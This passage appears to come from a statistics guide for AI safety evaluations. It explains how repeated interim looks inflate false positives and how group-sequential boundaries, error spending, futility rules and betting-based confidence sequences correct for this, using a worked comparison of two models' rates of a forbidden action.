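The running totals up to 20 looks come from the Washington slides. Those for 100 and 1,000 come from *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter that also gives 14.2% for five. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, another textbook chapter, simulated 10,000 clinical trials of a treatment with no effect and found false positives in 19% after ten looks. McPherson published the ten-look figure for doctors in a two-page note in 1974. He also told researchers in the note to fix the number and timing of their looks in the protocol, according to Gluud and Thorlund (2025) in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

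Unevenly spaced looks can raise the false-positive rate more than evenly spaced ones. The Washington slides give the example of one look after 10 observations and another after 10,000. The two tests share almost no data, so the overall false-positive rate is close to the 9.8% for two tests on separate data.

### Reproducing the five-look figure

A short simulation can check the table. If two models have the same rate, each month's batch shifts the measured difference between them up or down at random, and with enough events these shifts approximately follow a normal distribution. The program below draws five shifts for each of 100,000 studies, adds them up month by month, and divides each running total by its standard deviation. It then counts the studies in which any of the five results is beyond 1.96.

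```python
import numpy as np
looks = 5
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
batches = rng.standard_normal((100_000, looks))
z = batches.cumsum(axis=1) / np.sqrt(np.arange(1, looks + 1))
print((abs(z) > 1.96).any(axis=1).mean())
```

The answer should be within about 0.2 percentage points of 14.2%. Changing `looks` to 10 or 20 reproduces the other rows.

Yes-or-no results don't follow the normal curve in small samples, and the inflation is then smaller. Five coin tosses that all land the same way have a p-value of 0.06, so nobody can call a coin biased before the sixth toss. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reprints the 1969 figures for testing after every observation. After 100 observations, the total is 37.4% for normal data but 22.7% for yes-or-no data with even odds. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014) provides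 code that simulates the yes-or-no case, and it also gives 22.7%. (Anyone reusing the code should note that its loop runs one toss past the stated maximum.)

Rare events reduce the inflation further. If Models A and B both have a true rate of 1% and the trials are independent, Fisher's exact test gives a false positive at the first look only about 0.5% of the time, because 200 trials seldom contain enough events for a significant result. But if the evaluators ignore the clustering of runs within scenarios, the chance of a false positive at each look can exceed 5%. The table is therefore only a guide for the worked study. To estimate the study's error rate, the evaluators can run the scenario simulation from the previous section with equal rates for both models and apply their real test at all five looks.

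### Looking without end

If the looks never stop, a fixed threshold is certain to be crossed eventually. This follows from the *law of the iterated logarithm*. Let $S_n$ be the sum of $n$ independent results, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then, with probability 1,

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac{|S_n|}{\sqrt{2n\ln\ln n}} = 1.$$

The test statistic is $|S_n|/\sqrt{n}$, so it repeatedly reaches about $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$. This value grows extremely slowly but without limit, so the statistic eventually exceeds 1.96 or any other fixed threshold.

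The correlation formula gives a more intuitive reason. After the data have grown a hundredfold, the new test statistic has a correlation of only 0.1 with the old one, so the new test is nearly independent and has its own 5% chance of a false positive. A study without an end date can grow a hundredfold any number of times, so it has an unlimited number of these chances. Because each one requires a hundred times more data, the overall false-positive rate rises slowly, from 37% after 100 looks to 53% after 1,000.

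In a test with no limit on its running time, replacing 1.96 with a larger constant only delays the false alarm. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024), a paper on website experiments, proves that no constant significance threshold can work in such a test. Monitoring studies are therefore at the greatest risk of false positives.

### A simulation with 61% false claims

*AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) simulates evaluators who check the results after every trial. It studies language models that play two-player poker, where each hand costs $0.07 to $0.30 in computing, so evaluators have an incentive to stop early.

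The simulation used 71,439 hands played by 15 agent set-ups, with payoffs already adjusted to remove much of the luck. Subtracting each set-up's average payoff from its individual payoffs made the true effect exactly zero. Each of 2,000 simulated leaderboard entries then drew up to 5,000 hands at random from the pooled hands of all the set-ups. A monitor recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every hand from the 30th onwards and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero.

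The monitor flagged an effect in 1,227 of the 2,000 entries (61%), and all of these were false positives. Half of them came within the first 59 hands. With normally distributed payoffs, the same schedule would produce false positives in roughly half the entries. Poker payoffs are much more uneven, so an interval based on 30 hands is probably too narrow even for a single look. That would explain both the higher total and the early stops.

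The researchers also repeated the simulation with a real effect by adding a constant to every payoff, measured in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets in each hand). The monitor reported an effect in 86.6% of entries when the constant was 0.05, 97.4% when it was 0.1, and 100% when it was 0.2. It was only 1.4 times as likely to report an effect when the constant was 0.05 as when there was no effect, so such a report is very weak evidence of a small advantage.

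The researchers recalculated two *confidence sequences*, which are intervals designed for constant checking, at the hand where each false claim occurred. One contained zero in all 1,227 cases and the other in 1,226. When they were used as stopping rules instead, the first produced no false claims in 5,000 hands, but its payoff limits came from the data, which weakens its formal guarantee. The second, which is only approximate, produced false claims in 10.4% of entries, about twice its nominal 5%. It also detected a true effect of 0.1 in 81% of entries, after a median of about 960 hands.

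### Looks that evaluators forget to count

Evaluators are more likely to take looks without realizing it than to test after every trial and report the result as a single planned test, which few would do.

The most familiar form of repeated looking is adding runs when a result is almost significant. Ludbrook describes laboratory researchers who do a few more experiments at that point, and continue until the p-value reaches 0.05 or they give up. Even one extension raises the false-positive rate. Suppose evaluators double the number of trials only when the first p-value is between 0.05 and 0.20. They will do this in 15% of studies of identical models, and the false-positive rate will rise from 5% to 6.8%. Ludbrook considers it reasonable for researchers to recalculate how large a sample they need and carry on, but the final p-value then needs adjustment because the decision to continue depended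 on the first result. Ludbrook also reports an argument that no adjustment is needed, which the increase to 6.8% contradicts.

Stopping at the first failure inflates the estimated failure rate. If a model's true rate is 1% and evaluators always stop at the first failure, then report one divided by the number of trials they ran, their reported rates will average 4.7%. About one study in ten will see a failure within the first 10 trials and report a rate of 10% or more. The number of trials is useful information, but its reciprocal is a poor estimate of the true rate.

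Giving extra trials only to some models is a less obvious kind of repeated look. After the first month, evaluators might run 800 more trials on Model A, because its 3 events worry them, and leave Model B at 0 in 200. The extra trials will correct Model A's count if it was bad luck, but Model B's count will stand even if it was good luck. Leaderboards have a similar problem. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, note that evaluators cut an evaluation short when the ranking seems clear and extend it when two models seem close. In their simulation of a monitored leaderboard, 30% to 51% of runs contained at least one false statement about rank.

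Revising a prompt or grader after seeing the rates, then rerunning the evaluation, is another attempt at the same test. Suppose a model passes if it completes 300 trials without an event. A model with a true event rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing. If evaluators respond to each event by finding a fault in the prompt, fixing it and restarting the count, the chance of passing within five attempts is 22%, even if the fixes don't change the model's behaviour. Evaluators should fix real faults, but they also need to report the abandoned attempts.

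Dashboards make repeated looks routine. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) describes companies that track a rolling average of quality scores and page an on-call team when it falls. Li found that a standard test, repeated at every new score, gave a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. A rolling average discards old data, so looks far enough apart are independent, and the chance of a false alarm grows faster than it does with a running total. A team that tests each week's new data against a fixed target at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

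### Early stopping exaggerates the difference

Studies that stop earliest exaggerate the difference most, because they are the smallest and, as the previous section explained, small studies exaggerate the differences they find significant. In the worked example, Fisher's test at the first look requires at least 6 events against 0, a gap of 3 percentage points. If the true rates are 2% and 1%, any study that stops there will report at least three times the true difference. At the fifth look, a gap of 1.3 points can be enough, such as 23 events against 10 in 1,000 trials each.

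*Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulates trials of a treatment whose true effect is 0.35 standard deviations. Each trial had up to ten looks, with 15 new patients per group at each look, and used a stricter z threshold of 2.56 to keep the study-wide false-positive rate at 5%. A trial could stop at the first look only if the observed effect was at least 0.93, whereas 0.30 was enough at the tenth. The average estimate was 0.53 in the trials that reached significance and 0.23 in those that did not. Over all the trials it was 0.45, so averaging every result would still overestimate the effect.

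Adjusting the threshold for repeated looks therefore does not correct the estimate. According to the chapter, when a study stops early for benefit, the ordinary confidence interval is also too narrow and the ordinary p-value is too small. Adjusted estimates exist, but researchers rarely use them.

When there is no true difference, 14.2% of studies with five unadjusted looks end with an interval that excludes zero, so coverage falls from 95% to 85.8%. In the poker simulation, coverage was 39%. Among the studies that stopped early, coverage was zero, because the monitor stopped a study only when the interval excluded the true value.

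### When looking does no harm

Evaluators can check the running rate as often as they like if they fix the number of trials in advance, complete all of them whatever the results, and test once at the end. The final test keeps its 5% false-positive rate because the earlier looks did not affect which data it used. Evaluators must also keep the scenarios, prompts and grading rules unchanged and announce nothing early. These conditions are harder to keep once people have seen the results. Penn State's *Treatment Effects Monitoring; Safety Monitoring* warns that investigators who learn interim results may become less objective for the rest of a trial. Similarly, a human grader who knows that Model A has had more events so far could easily grade its next ambiguous trial more harshly.

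Clinical trials give interim results to a committee of three to nine outside experts so that the study team doesn't see them. An evaluation team could give its interim results to one person who does no grading, or to a script that hides the event counts.

Quality checks don't raise the false-positive rate if they reveal nothing about the outcome. For example, evaluators can count launched attempts, look for truncated outputs and confirm that the model snapshot hasn't changed. Counts of infrastructure failures can hint at the outcome when they are broken down by model, because the forbidden action may itself cause crashes. A total across all models reveals less.

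Stopping a study early without making any claim cannot create a false positive, though it reduces power. But a safety evaluation that ends early because "nothing was happening" tends to reassure people, and evaluators who allow that reassurance have made a claim.

The timing of a look also affects the false-positive rate. *Sequential Analysis* stresses that the decision to look must not depend on the data, even in designs that allow a flexible schedule. If the evaluators bring the third look forward by two weeks because Model A has just had a cluster of events, they are testing when the difference is unusually large.

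## Correcting for a fixed number of planned looks

Testing for a difference at five looks with the ordinary threshold of 1.96 gives a study-wide false-positive rate of about 14%. Evaluators who decide in advance how many looks to take can bring the rate back to 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each one. These stricter thresholds form a *planned-look boundary*. The method comes from clinical trials. Pocock (1977), in *Group sequential methods in design and analysis of clinical-trials*, argued that when patients enter a trial one after another, fixing their number is ethically unjustified, but that the existing methods for continuous testing were often impracticable. Pocock proposed testing after each of several equal-sized groups of patients. In the worked study, each month's batch of trials is such a group.

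### Dividing the 5%

Each threshold applies to the test statistic $z$, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error. Four common designs divide the permitted 5% error differently:

- **Bonferroni** gives each of the five looks 1%. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the total is at most 5% however the looks are related. Because the looks share data, the real total is only about 3%, and the thresholds are stricter than they need to be.
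- **Pocock** also uses the same threshold throughout, but takes the shared data into account, so the total is 5%.
- **O'Brien–Fleming**, published in 1979, starts with a very high threshold and lowers it at each look. At look $k$ of $K$, the threshold is $c\sqrt{K/k}$, and for five looks $c$ is 2.04.
- **Haybittle–Peto** requires a p-value below 0.001 at every early look and uses the ordinary 0.05 at the last. The total can slightly exceed 5%, but it can't exceed 5.4%.

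The table gives the threshold for $z$ in either direction, with the matching p-value in brackets:

| Look | Bonferroni | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.58 (0.01) | 2.41 (0.0158) | 4.56 (0.000005) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 2 | 2.58 (0.01) | 2.41 (0.0158) | 3.23 (0.0013) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 3 | 2.58 (0.01) | 2.41 (0.0158) | 2.63 (0.0085) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 4 | 2.58 (0.01) | 2.41 (0.0158) | 2.28 (0.0228) | 3.29 (0.001) |
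| 5 | 2.58 (0.01) | 2.41 (0.0158) | 2.04 (0.0417) | 1.96 (0.05) |

*Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) lists the same Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming thresholds for a one-sided error of 2.5%, which is half of a two-sided 5%. Some versions of Haybittle–Peto use 3.5 at the early looks. Readers can check any column by using its thresholds in the simulation from the previous section. For example, replacing `1.96` with `[4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28, 2.04]` lowers the false-positive rate from 14.2% to about 5%.

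Under O'Brien–Fleming, the observed difference needed at the first look is five times the difference needed at the fifth. With 200 independent trials per model, stopping at the first look would take 20 events against none, compared with 6 against none under Pocock. The strict early threshold is useful when early results may be unrepresentative, for instance because the first month's 50 scenarios were unusually tempting. According to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, most trial statisticians had come to favour O'Brien–Fleming or Haybittle–Peto by the late 1990s or early 2000s.

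### Models A and B over five looks

Suppose the evaluators chose O'Brien–Fleming before the first month, and that Model A has no more infrastructure failures after its first 12. They calculate $z$ from the running totals, dividing events by working attempts and allowing for the assumed design effect of 1.9:

$$z = \frac{\hat p_A-\hat p_B}{\sqrt{1.9\,\bar p(1-\bar p)(1/n_A+1/n_B)}},$$

where $\bar p$ is the rate for both models combined.

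| Look | Model A | Model B | $z$ | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/188 | 0/200 | 1.30 | None |
| 2 | 10/388 | 1/400 | 2.02 | Uncorrected 1.96 |
| 3 | 15/588 | 4/600 | 1.88 | None |
| 4 | 20/788 | 7/800 | 1.86 | None |
| 5 | 28/988 | 10/1,000 | 2.17 | Uncorrected 1.96, O'Brien–Fleming, Haybittle–Peto |

Evaluators using the uncorrected threshold would have stopped in the second month and reported that Model A takes the forbidden action ten times as often as Model B. After five months, the ratio was less than three. With O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, they would have declared a difference at the fifth look, and with Pocock or Bonferroni thresholds they would not have declared one at any look.

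The evaluators can't now switch to the design that gives the answer they prefer, because choosing a design after seeing the data would raise the false-positive rate again. The result also depends on the design effect. With a design effect above 2.14, which corresponds to an intraclass correlation above 0.38, $z$ would fall below 2.04 and the study would end without declaring a difference.

### When the schedule changes

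The thresholds in the table assume five equally spaced looks. Real schedules don't always keep to this. *Interim analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes one example, the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which randomised 3,837 patients to propranolol or a placebo and planned seven looks with O'Brien–Fleming thresholds. At the sixth look, $z$ was 2.82 against a threshold of 2.23, and the monitoring board stopped the trial almost a year early. Critics later pointed out that the board had met on calendar dates, with unequal numbers of deaths between meetings, and asked what would have happened if it had added a meeting.

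Lan and DeMets solved this problem with *error spending*. Evaluators fix a function $\alpha(t)$ that gives the total error they may have used after a fraction $t$ of the planned information. For the worked study, $t$ is roughly the number of trials so far divided by the planned 1,000. Two common functions are

$$\alpha_{OF}(t) = 2-2\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt t}\right), \qquad \alpha_{P}(t)=\alpha\ln\bigl(1+(e-1)t\bigr).$$

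Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha/2$. The first function produces thresholds close to O'Brien–Fleming's and the second produces thresholds close to Pocock's. Both formulas describe an error in one direction. For a two-sided 5% test, evaluators set $\alpha$ to 0.025, which makes $z_{\alpha/2}$ equal to 2.24, and apply the resulting threshold in both directions. Over both directions together, the functions allow this much error:

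| Share of planned trials | O'Brien–Fleming type | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0001% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 0.08% | 2.6% |
| 60% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

At each look, software finds the threshold $c_k$ that uses exactly the newly available error:

$$\Pr(\text{no earlier crossing and } Z_k \ge c_k) = \alpha(t_k)-\alpha(t_{k-1}).$$

This calculation needs only the past and present looks, so evaluators don't have to know when the next one will be or how many remain. If the second look of the worked study came after 500 trials instead of 400, the O'Brien–Fleming-type function would lower that look's threshold from 3.35 to about 2.96.

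Evaluators could abuse the freedom to move looks, for example by adding one when a result is close to the threshold. DeMets and Lan report that more than doubling the frequency of looks in response to a strong trend has very little effect on the total error under either function. But deliberate abuse of a badly chosen function can double the total error, so the timing of looks should still not depend on the results.

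Changing the maximum number of trials in response to the results is much riskier. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from an international council of medicines regulators and drug companies, warns that changing a clinical trial's size after seeing the estimated effect can more than double the false-positive rate if the analysis ignores the change. If Model B had ended just short of a threshold, error spending would not justify running another 200 trials and testing again at 2.04, because the study would already have used its full 5% false-positive allowance.

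### Boundaries for a handful of events

Pocock derived the thresholds for normally distributed responses, and they can be badly wrong when events are rare. Suppose two models each get 200 independent trials. If one model has four events and the other has none, $z$ is 2.01, which is above 1.96, the usual threshold for a single test at the 5% level. But if the models have the same event rate, four events will all come from one model about 12.5% of the time. With six events against none, $z$ is 2.47, which crosses Pocock's threshold. That threshold is meant to correspond to a p-value of 0.0158, but the exact p-value is about 0.03.

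Evaluators can avoid the approximation by *enumeration*, which means listing every possible count and adding up the probabilities. The calculation is easiest for one model. Suppose evaluators want to test whether a model's rate is above 1%, and plan to look at the results after 200 and 400 independent trials. They allow a false-positive rate of 2% at the first look and 5% in total.

The normal formula puts the first threshold at 5 events. But a model with a true rate of exactly 1% has 5 or more events in 200 trials 5.2% of the time, so the first look alone would exceed the limit for the whole study. Enumeration finds thresholds that work:

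1. Calculate the binomial probability of each count after 200 trials at a true rate of 1%. The chance of 6 or more events is 1.6%, which is within the 2% limit, so the first threshold is 6.
2. Keep only the studies that continue, which have 0 to 5 events. For each of these counts, work out the chance of every possible count in the next 200 trials, and add together all the ways of reaching each total.
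3. Find the lowest second threshold that keeps the combined error within 5%. A threshold of 8 gives 5.5%, which is too high. A threshold of 9 gives 3.0%.

The total falls short of 5% because thresholds must be whole numbers of events. Exact boundaries therefore lose some power, especially when events are very rare.

For two models, the program enumerates pairs of counts instead. The chance of each pair depends on the unknown rate that the models share under the null hypothesis, so evaluators repeat the calculation over a range of plausible rates and choose thresholds that keep the false positive rate at or below 5% for all of them. Alternatively, they can condition on the total number of events, as Fisher's exact test does. Neither approach accounts for repeated runs of the same scenario. If a study includes such runs, evaluators can simulate scenarios with equal rates for both models, as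 in the power calculation, and raise the thresholds until no more than 5% of simulated studies cross one.

### A sequential study of rare-event predictions

*Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) shows how much error a boundary can prevent when a study makes many decisions at many looks. The paper considers a statistical model that estimates patients' risk of a rare outcome as records accumulate. Doctors would refer a patient whose risk is at or above a set threshold. The method certifies the decision for a type of patient, or profile, once the whole interval for that profile's risk lies on one side of the threshold.

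In one simulation, Foo and Chang placed 40 patient profiles exactly on the referral level, so any interval that excluded the level was an error. With ordinary 95% intervals and a single look, 18.9% of 1,000 simulated studies had at least one error, because each study had 40 chances to make one. With 20 looks, 76.2% did. They then used a band fixed in advance that divides the 5% error rate equally among all 800 combinations of profile and look. This Bonferroni correction raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 4.003, and it reduced the share of studies with an error to 0.4%. Some of these errors would not lead to a wrong referral decision, since an interval entirely above the level still gives the right decision for a patient exactly on it.

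The correction makes the intervals about twice as wide, so reaching the same precision takes roughly four times as much data. Most of that increase comes from the 40 profiles, which already require a multiplier of 3.227 at a single look. Going from one look to 20 then requires about 54% more data. The error of 0.4% against a limit of 5% suggests that a method using the overlap between looks and profiles could need less data.

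Foo and Chang also applied the method to a sample of 300,000 US births with 1,660 infant deaths. They did not allow certification at looks with fewer than 80 expected deaths, because the normal approximation is unreliable with so few. The worked AI study has only 38 events across Models A and B after all five looks. Its comparison is far simpler than a risk model with twelve predictors, so 80 is not a general minimum. Still, it is sensible for any study to require some minimum number of events before stopping.

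The birth records also show that a study with a valid boundary can still stop at the wrong time. A rule that measured uncertainty across all babies stopped after 141,345 births in every simulated ordering of the records. By then, most babies' risks were clearly low, but 57% of the profiles that might need referral were still unresolved. A rule that looked only at those profiles never reached certification. An AI evaluation has the same problem if most of its scenarios offer little temptation. Its overall interval may be narrow while the rate in the few dangerous scenarios remains very uncertain.

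When Foo and Chang left a curved relationship out of the risk model in another simulation, every study that stopped certified at least one wrong decision, even with the corrected band. A boundary for repeated looks can't correct a mistaken model or a biased grader.

### Stopping for futility

Evaluators may also want to stop when the study is unlikely to find a difference. This is called stopping for *futility*. One common rule uses *conditional power*, the chance of crossing the final threshold given the results so far and an assumption about the true difference. For current statistic $z_t$, final threshold $c$ and a true difference that would give an average $z$ of $\theta$ at the end of the study,

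$$\text{conditional power}=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-z_t\sqrt t-\theta(1-t)}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right).$$

At the fourth look of the worked study, with 20 events against 7, the conditional power is about 53% if the observed difference is the true one, so continuing makes sense. If the counts had been 12 against 9, the conditional power would be about 1%, even if the true difference were as large as the one the study had 80% power to detect. Stopping then would avoid the last 200 trials per model and barely reduce the study's power. Claiming that the models are equally safe would still require an equivalence test with its own boundary for repeated looks.

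A futility rule can be binding or non-binding. With a *binding* rule, evaluators must stop when they reach it. Some studies that would have become false positives then end early, so the thresholds for declaring a difference can be slightly lower. But if evaluators continue anyway, those lower thresholds no longer keep the false-positive rate within 5%. With a *non-binding* rule, evaluators calculate the thresholds as if there were no futility rule, so they can ignore the rule and still keep the false-positive rate within 5%.

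Non-binding rules are the safer choice for AI evaluations because developers often have good reasons to continue, such as needing a more precise estimate of the rate or seeing a new kind of event in the last batch. The draft guideline generally recommends methods that remain valid when the people monitoring a trial depart from the planned rule. RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on adaptive trial designs* reports similar advice in the final guidance from the FDA, the US medicines regulator. Under that guidance, companies that want this flexibility should say in advance what might lead them to depart from the rule.

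### The cost in extra trials

A boundary makes it harder to declare a difference, so keeping the same power requires a larger maximum sample. With five looks and 80% power, O'Brien–Fleming needs about 3% more trials than a single test, Pocock about 23% more, and Bonferroni over a third more. Haybittle–Peto needs no extra trials because its last threshold is the ordinary 1.96. The increase is smaller with fewer looks. Software output in *Sequential methods and trial protocols* implies an increase of about 15% for three Pocock looks at 90% power.

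With the worked study's design effect, detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% takes about 4,400 trials per model in a single test. That rises to about 4,500 with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries and 5,400 with Pocock boundaries.

These are maximums, and a study that stops early uses fewer trials. If the true difference is the one the study was designed to detect, a Pocock design stops at the first of five looks about 15% of the time, and an O'Brien–Fleming design about once in 2,000 studies. Pocock is therefore worth considering when each trial is expensive and a large difference is plausible. For most safety evaluations, O'Brien–Fleming is a better default because it adds few trials to the maximum and leaves the final test almost as sensitive as the test in a study with only one look.

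### Estimates after an early stop

A boundary controls false positives, but studies that stop early still tend to exaggerate the effect. Under the draft guideline, companies should assess this bias when they plan a trial and use adjusted estimates where good methods exist.

The simplest way to adjust the interval is to replace 1.96 with the threshold for the current look. If the normal approximation holds, every one of the resulting *repeated confidence intervals* contains the true difference in at least 95% of studies. At the second look, the ordinary interval for Model A's rate minus Model B's runs from just above 0 to 4.6 percentage points. The threshold at that look is 3.23, so the repeated interval runs from −1.4 to 6.1 points. At the fifth look, the threshold is 2.04 and the repeated interval runs from 0.1 to 3.6 points. Repeated intervals remain valid even if the evaluators stop for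 a reason unrelated to the boundary, such as running out of money.

Calculating an adjusted p-value requires ranking the possible results by how extreme they are. The usual ranking treats crossing the boundary at an earlier look as more extreme than any crossing at a later one. The p-value is then the probability, if there is no true difference, of crossing the boundary at an earlier look or getting a result at least as large as the observed one at the same look. In the worked study, it is about 0.04, compared with 0.03 when the evaluators ignore the earlier looks.

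The same order gives a *median-unbiased estimate*, which is equally likely to be too high or too low over repeated studies. But it makes no correction when a study stops at the first look, because the study could not have stopped earlier. A *bias-adjusted estimate* does lower the result in that case. It is the true difference at which the ordinary estimate, averaged over repeated studies with the same design, would equal the one observed. Evaluators should state in the plan which adjusted estimate they will use and report the ordinary one beside it, so that readers can see how much the adjustment changes the result.

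### What carries over from clinical trials

The mathematics also applies to AI evaluations when each batch of trials is independent of the earlier ones and contains enough events. The advice to fix the looks and the analysis in advance applies too, as does the advice to keep interim results away from people who could influence the rest of the study. DeMets and Lan also advise against treating a boundary as an absolute rule. The board of the heart attack trial considered both whether $z$ had crossed the boundary and how long patients would need the drug.

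Evaluators of AI often have less reason to look early than clinical researchers do. Patients may take years to enrol, and each one may receive an inferior treatment, whereas an evaluator can sometimes run all 1,000 trials in a day and test once. The draft guideline similarly notes that adaptive designs may not help drug trials when patients enrol quickly relative to the time needed to measure the outcome. Interim looks are more useful in AI evaluation when trials are expensive, when new scenarios take months to write, or when the model is already in use and could harm people while the study continues.

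The two errors also have different consequences. Drug trials require strong evidence to declare a benefit, because many patients may take the drug as a result. Monitoring boards often accept weaker evidence of harm, and Lan and DeMets recommend asymmetric boundaries for comparisons with a placebo. A safety evaluator could likewise use a low threshold for pausing a model's release and a strict one for declaring it safer than its rival. The evaluator should state an error rate for each threshold and should not announce a pause as a finding.

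A model or its grader may change between looks, whereas a drug usually stays the same throughout a trial, and no threshold can correct for such a change. Monitoring may also have no final look, which leaves no set number of looks to divide the 5% among. Lindon, who works at Netflix, makes this objection about software releases, where engineers watch measurements, including scores from language-model graders, as they arrive. Planned-look boundaries need a small number of looks fixed in advance, and error spending needs a planned total, but a team that checks a deployed model every day for as long as it is in use has neither.

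## Methods that stay valid at every look

A team that checks a deployed model every day needs a measure of evidence whose error rate doesn't depend on how often the team checks or when it stops. One way to build such a measure is to imagine a gambler betting against the null hypothesis.

### A fair bet

Suppose the null hypothesis is that Model A takes the forbidden action in at most 1% of trials. A gambler who suspects that the rate is 2% starts with $1 and bets on every trial. After an event, the gambler's money grows by a factor of 0.02/0.01, so it doubles. After a trial without an event, it changes by a factor of 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average factor is

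$$0.01\times\frac{0.02}{0.01}+0.99\times\frac{0.98}{0.99}=1,$$

so the bet is fair. If the true rate is lower, the gambler loses money on average. No rule for when to stop can turn a series of fair or losing bets into an average profit.

This limits how often the gambler can get rich when the null hypothesis is true. Suppose many such gamblers each start with $1 and stop if they reach $20. If more than 5% of them got there, their winnings alone would bring the average above $1, which is impossible. *Ville's inequality* states this for any error rate $\alpha$:

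$$\Pr(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha)\le\alpha.$$

The gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, even with an unlimited number of looks. With that many looks, an ordinary test statistic is certain to cross 1.96 eventually.

We assume for now that the trials are independent. The gambler has $1.22 after the first month, with 3 events in 188 working attempts, and $22 after the second, with 10 events in 388. The evaluators could stop there and conclude that Model A's rate is above 1%, even if they had never planned a second look.

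The gambler's wealth is an *e-process*. *CELEUS* (2026), which presents a system for evaluating language models, defines this as a process that is never negative, starts at 1, and averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis at any stopping time. A stopping time is any decision to stop that uses only the information available so far. The wealth at a stopping time is an *e-value*, and its reciprocal is a p-value that stays valid under repeated checking. ERCIM News, a research magazine, traces the idea through Ville's and Doob's work on random processes, Kelly's on information theory, and the sequential analysis of Wald, Robbins and Darling.

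### A confidence sequence for a yes-or-no behaviour

The gambler above did well because 2% was a reasonable guess. To avoid relying on one guess, evaluators can divide the starting dollar among many gamblers, each with a different guess. The combined bet is still fair. If they spread the money evenly over all rates from 0% to 100%, the total wealth has a simple formula, called a *beta-binomial mixture*. After $x$ events in $n$ trials, the wealth from betting against a candidate rate $m$ is

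$$K_n(m)=\frac{\int_0^1 q^x(1-q)^{n-x}\,dq}{m^x(1-m)^{n-x}}=\frac{1}{(n+1)\Pr(X=x\mid m)},$$

where $\Pr(X=x\mid m)$ is the ordinary binomial probability of the observed count.

Evaluators can turn this into an interval as follows:

1. Before the first trial, choose the error rate and how to spread the money. For 95% confidence, the limit is 20.
2. At each look, calculate the wealth against every candidate rate.
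3. Permanently rule out each rate whose wealth has reached 20.
4. Report the lowest and highest rates that remain.

The true rate is one of the candidates, and the wealth against it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. So there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true rate. A series with this property is called a *confidence sequence*.

When Model B had no events in 200 trials, the remaining rates were those with $201\times(1-m)^{200}>0.05$, which gives an upper limit of 4.1%. The exact interval for a single look gave 1.8%. A short program reproduces the calculation for one look:

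```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import binom
rates = np.linspace(0, 1, 100_001)
def interval(events, trials, alpha=0.05):
    keep = rates[(trials + 1) * binom.pmf(events, trials, rates) > alpha]
    return keep.min(), keep.max()
print(interval(0, 200), interval(28, 988))
```

The second result, for Model A after five months, is an interval of 1.3% to 5.3%, compared with 2.0% to 4.1% for a single-look Wilson interval.

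Much of the extra width comes from gamblers who bet on rates such as 40% or 80%, which nobody expects for a forbidden action. Evaluators can put more money on low rates, as long as they do so before seeing any results. One choice is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 50, which has an average of about 2%. The sequence stays valid if the true rate turns out to be 50%, but the interval is then much wider. This table gives the upper limit for a model with no events in independent trials:

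| Method, at 95% confidence | 200 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Exact interval, one look | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Exact interval, Bonferroni for five looks | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Confidence sequence, money mostly on low rates | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Confidence sequence, money spread evenly | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Hoeffding confidence sequence | 19.2% | 9.5% |

The last row uses a simpler formula. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives it for experiments that change a model's internal workings to test explanations of its behaviour. It takes Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its true value, and divides the error allowance over infinitely many looks. For any score between 0 and 1, the half-width after $n$ trials is

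$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}},\qquad \delta_n=\frac{6\times0.05}{\pi^2n^2}.$$

At 200 trials, a Hoeffding confidence sequence has a margin of 19 percentage points on either side of the observed rate, whatever that rate is. The formula uses only the range of the scores, so it allows for as much variation at a rate of 1% as at 50%. Even if no events occurred, the upper limit would not fall to 4.1% until after more than 6,000 trials. In Asiaee's experiments, sequences based on betting needed 10 to 30 times less data than Hoeffding sequences to establish a claim. Evaluators studying rare behaviours should check which kind their software uses.

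### Repeated runs of one scenario

The calculations above are wrong for the worked study if runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results. A gambler paid as if every run had a 1% chance would profit from that similarity and could reach $20 far too often under the null hypothesis.

The gambler can fix this by making one bet per scenario and settling it after all four runs. The gambler's money is then multiplied by the average of the four runs' factors. With one event in four runs, for example, the factor is $(2+3\times0.99)/4$, or 1.24. If the overall rate is 1%, the expected factor is still 1, however strongly the runs are correlated. The method requires the evaluators to draw each scenario independently of earlier results, and the gambler to choose the bet before seeing any of that scenario's runs.

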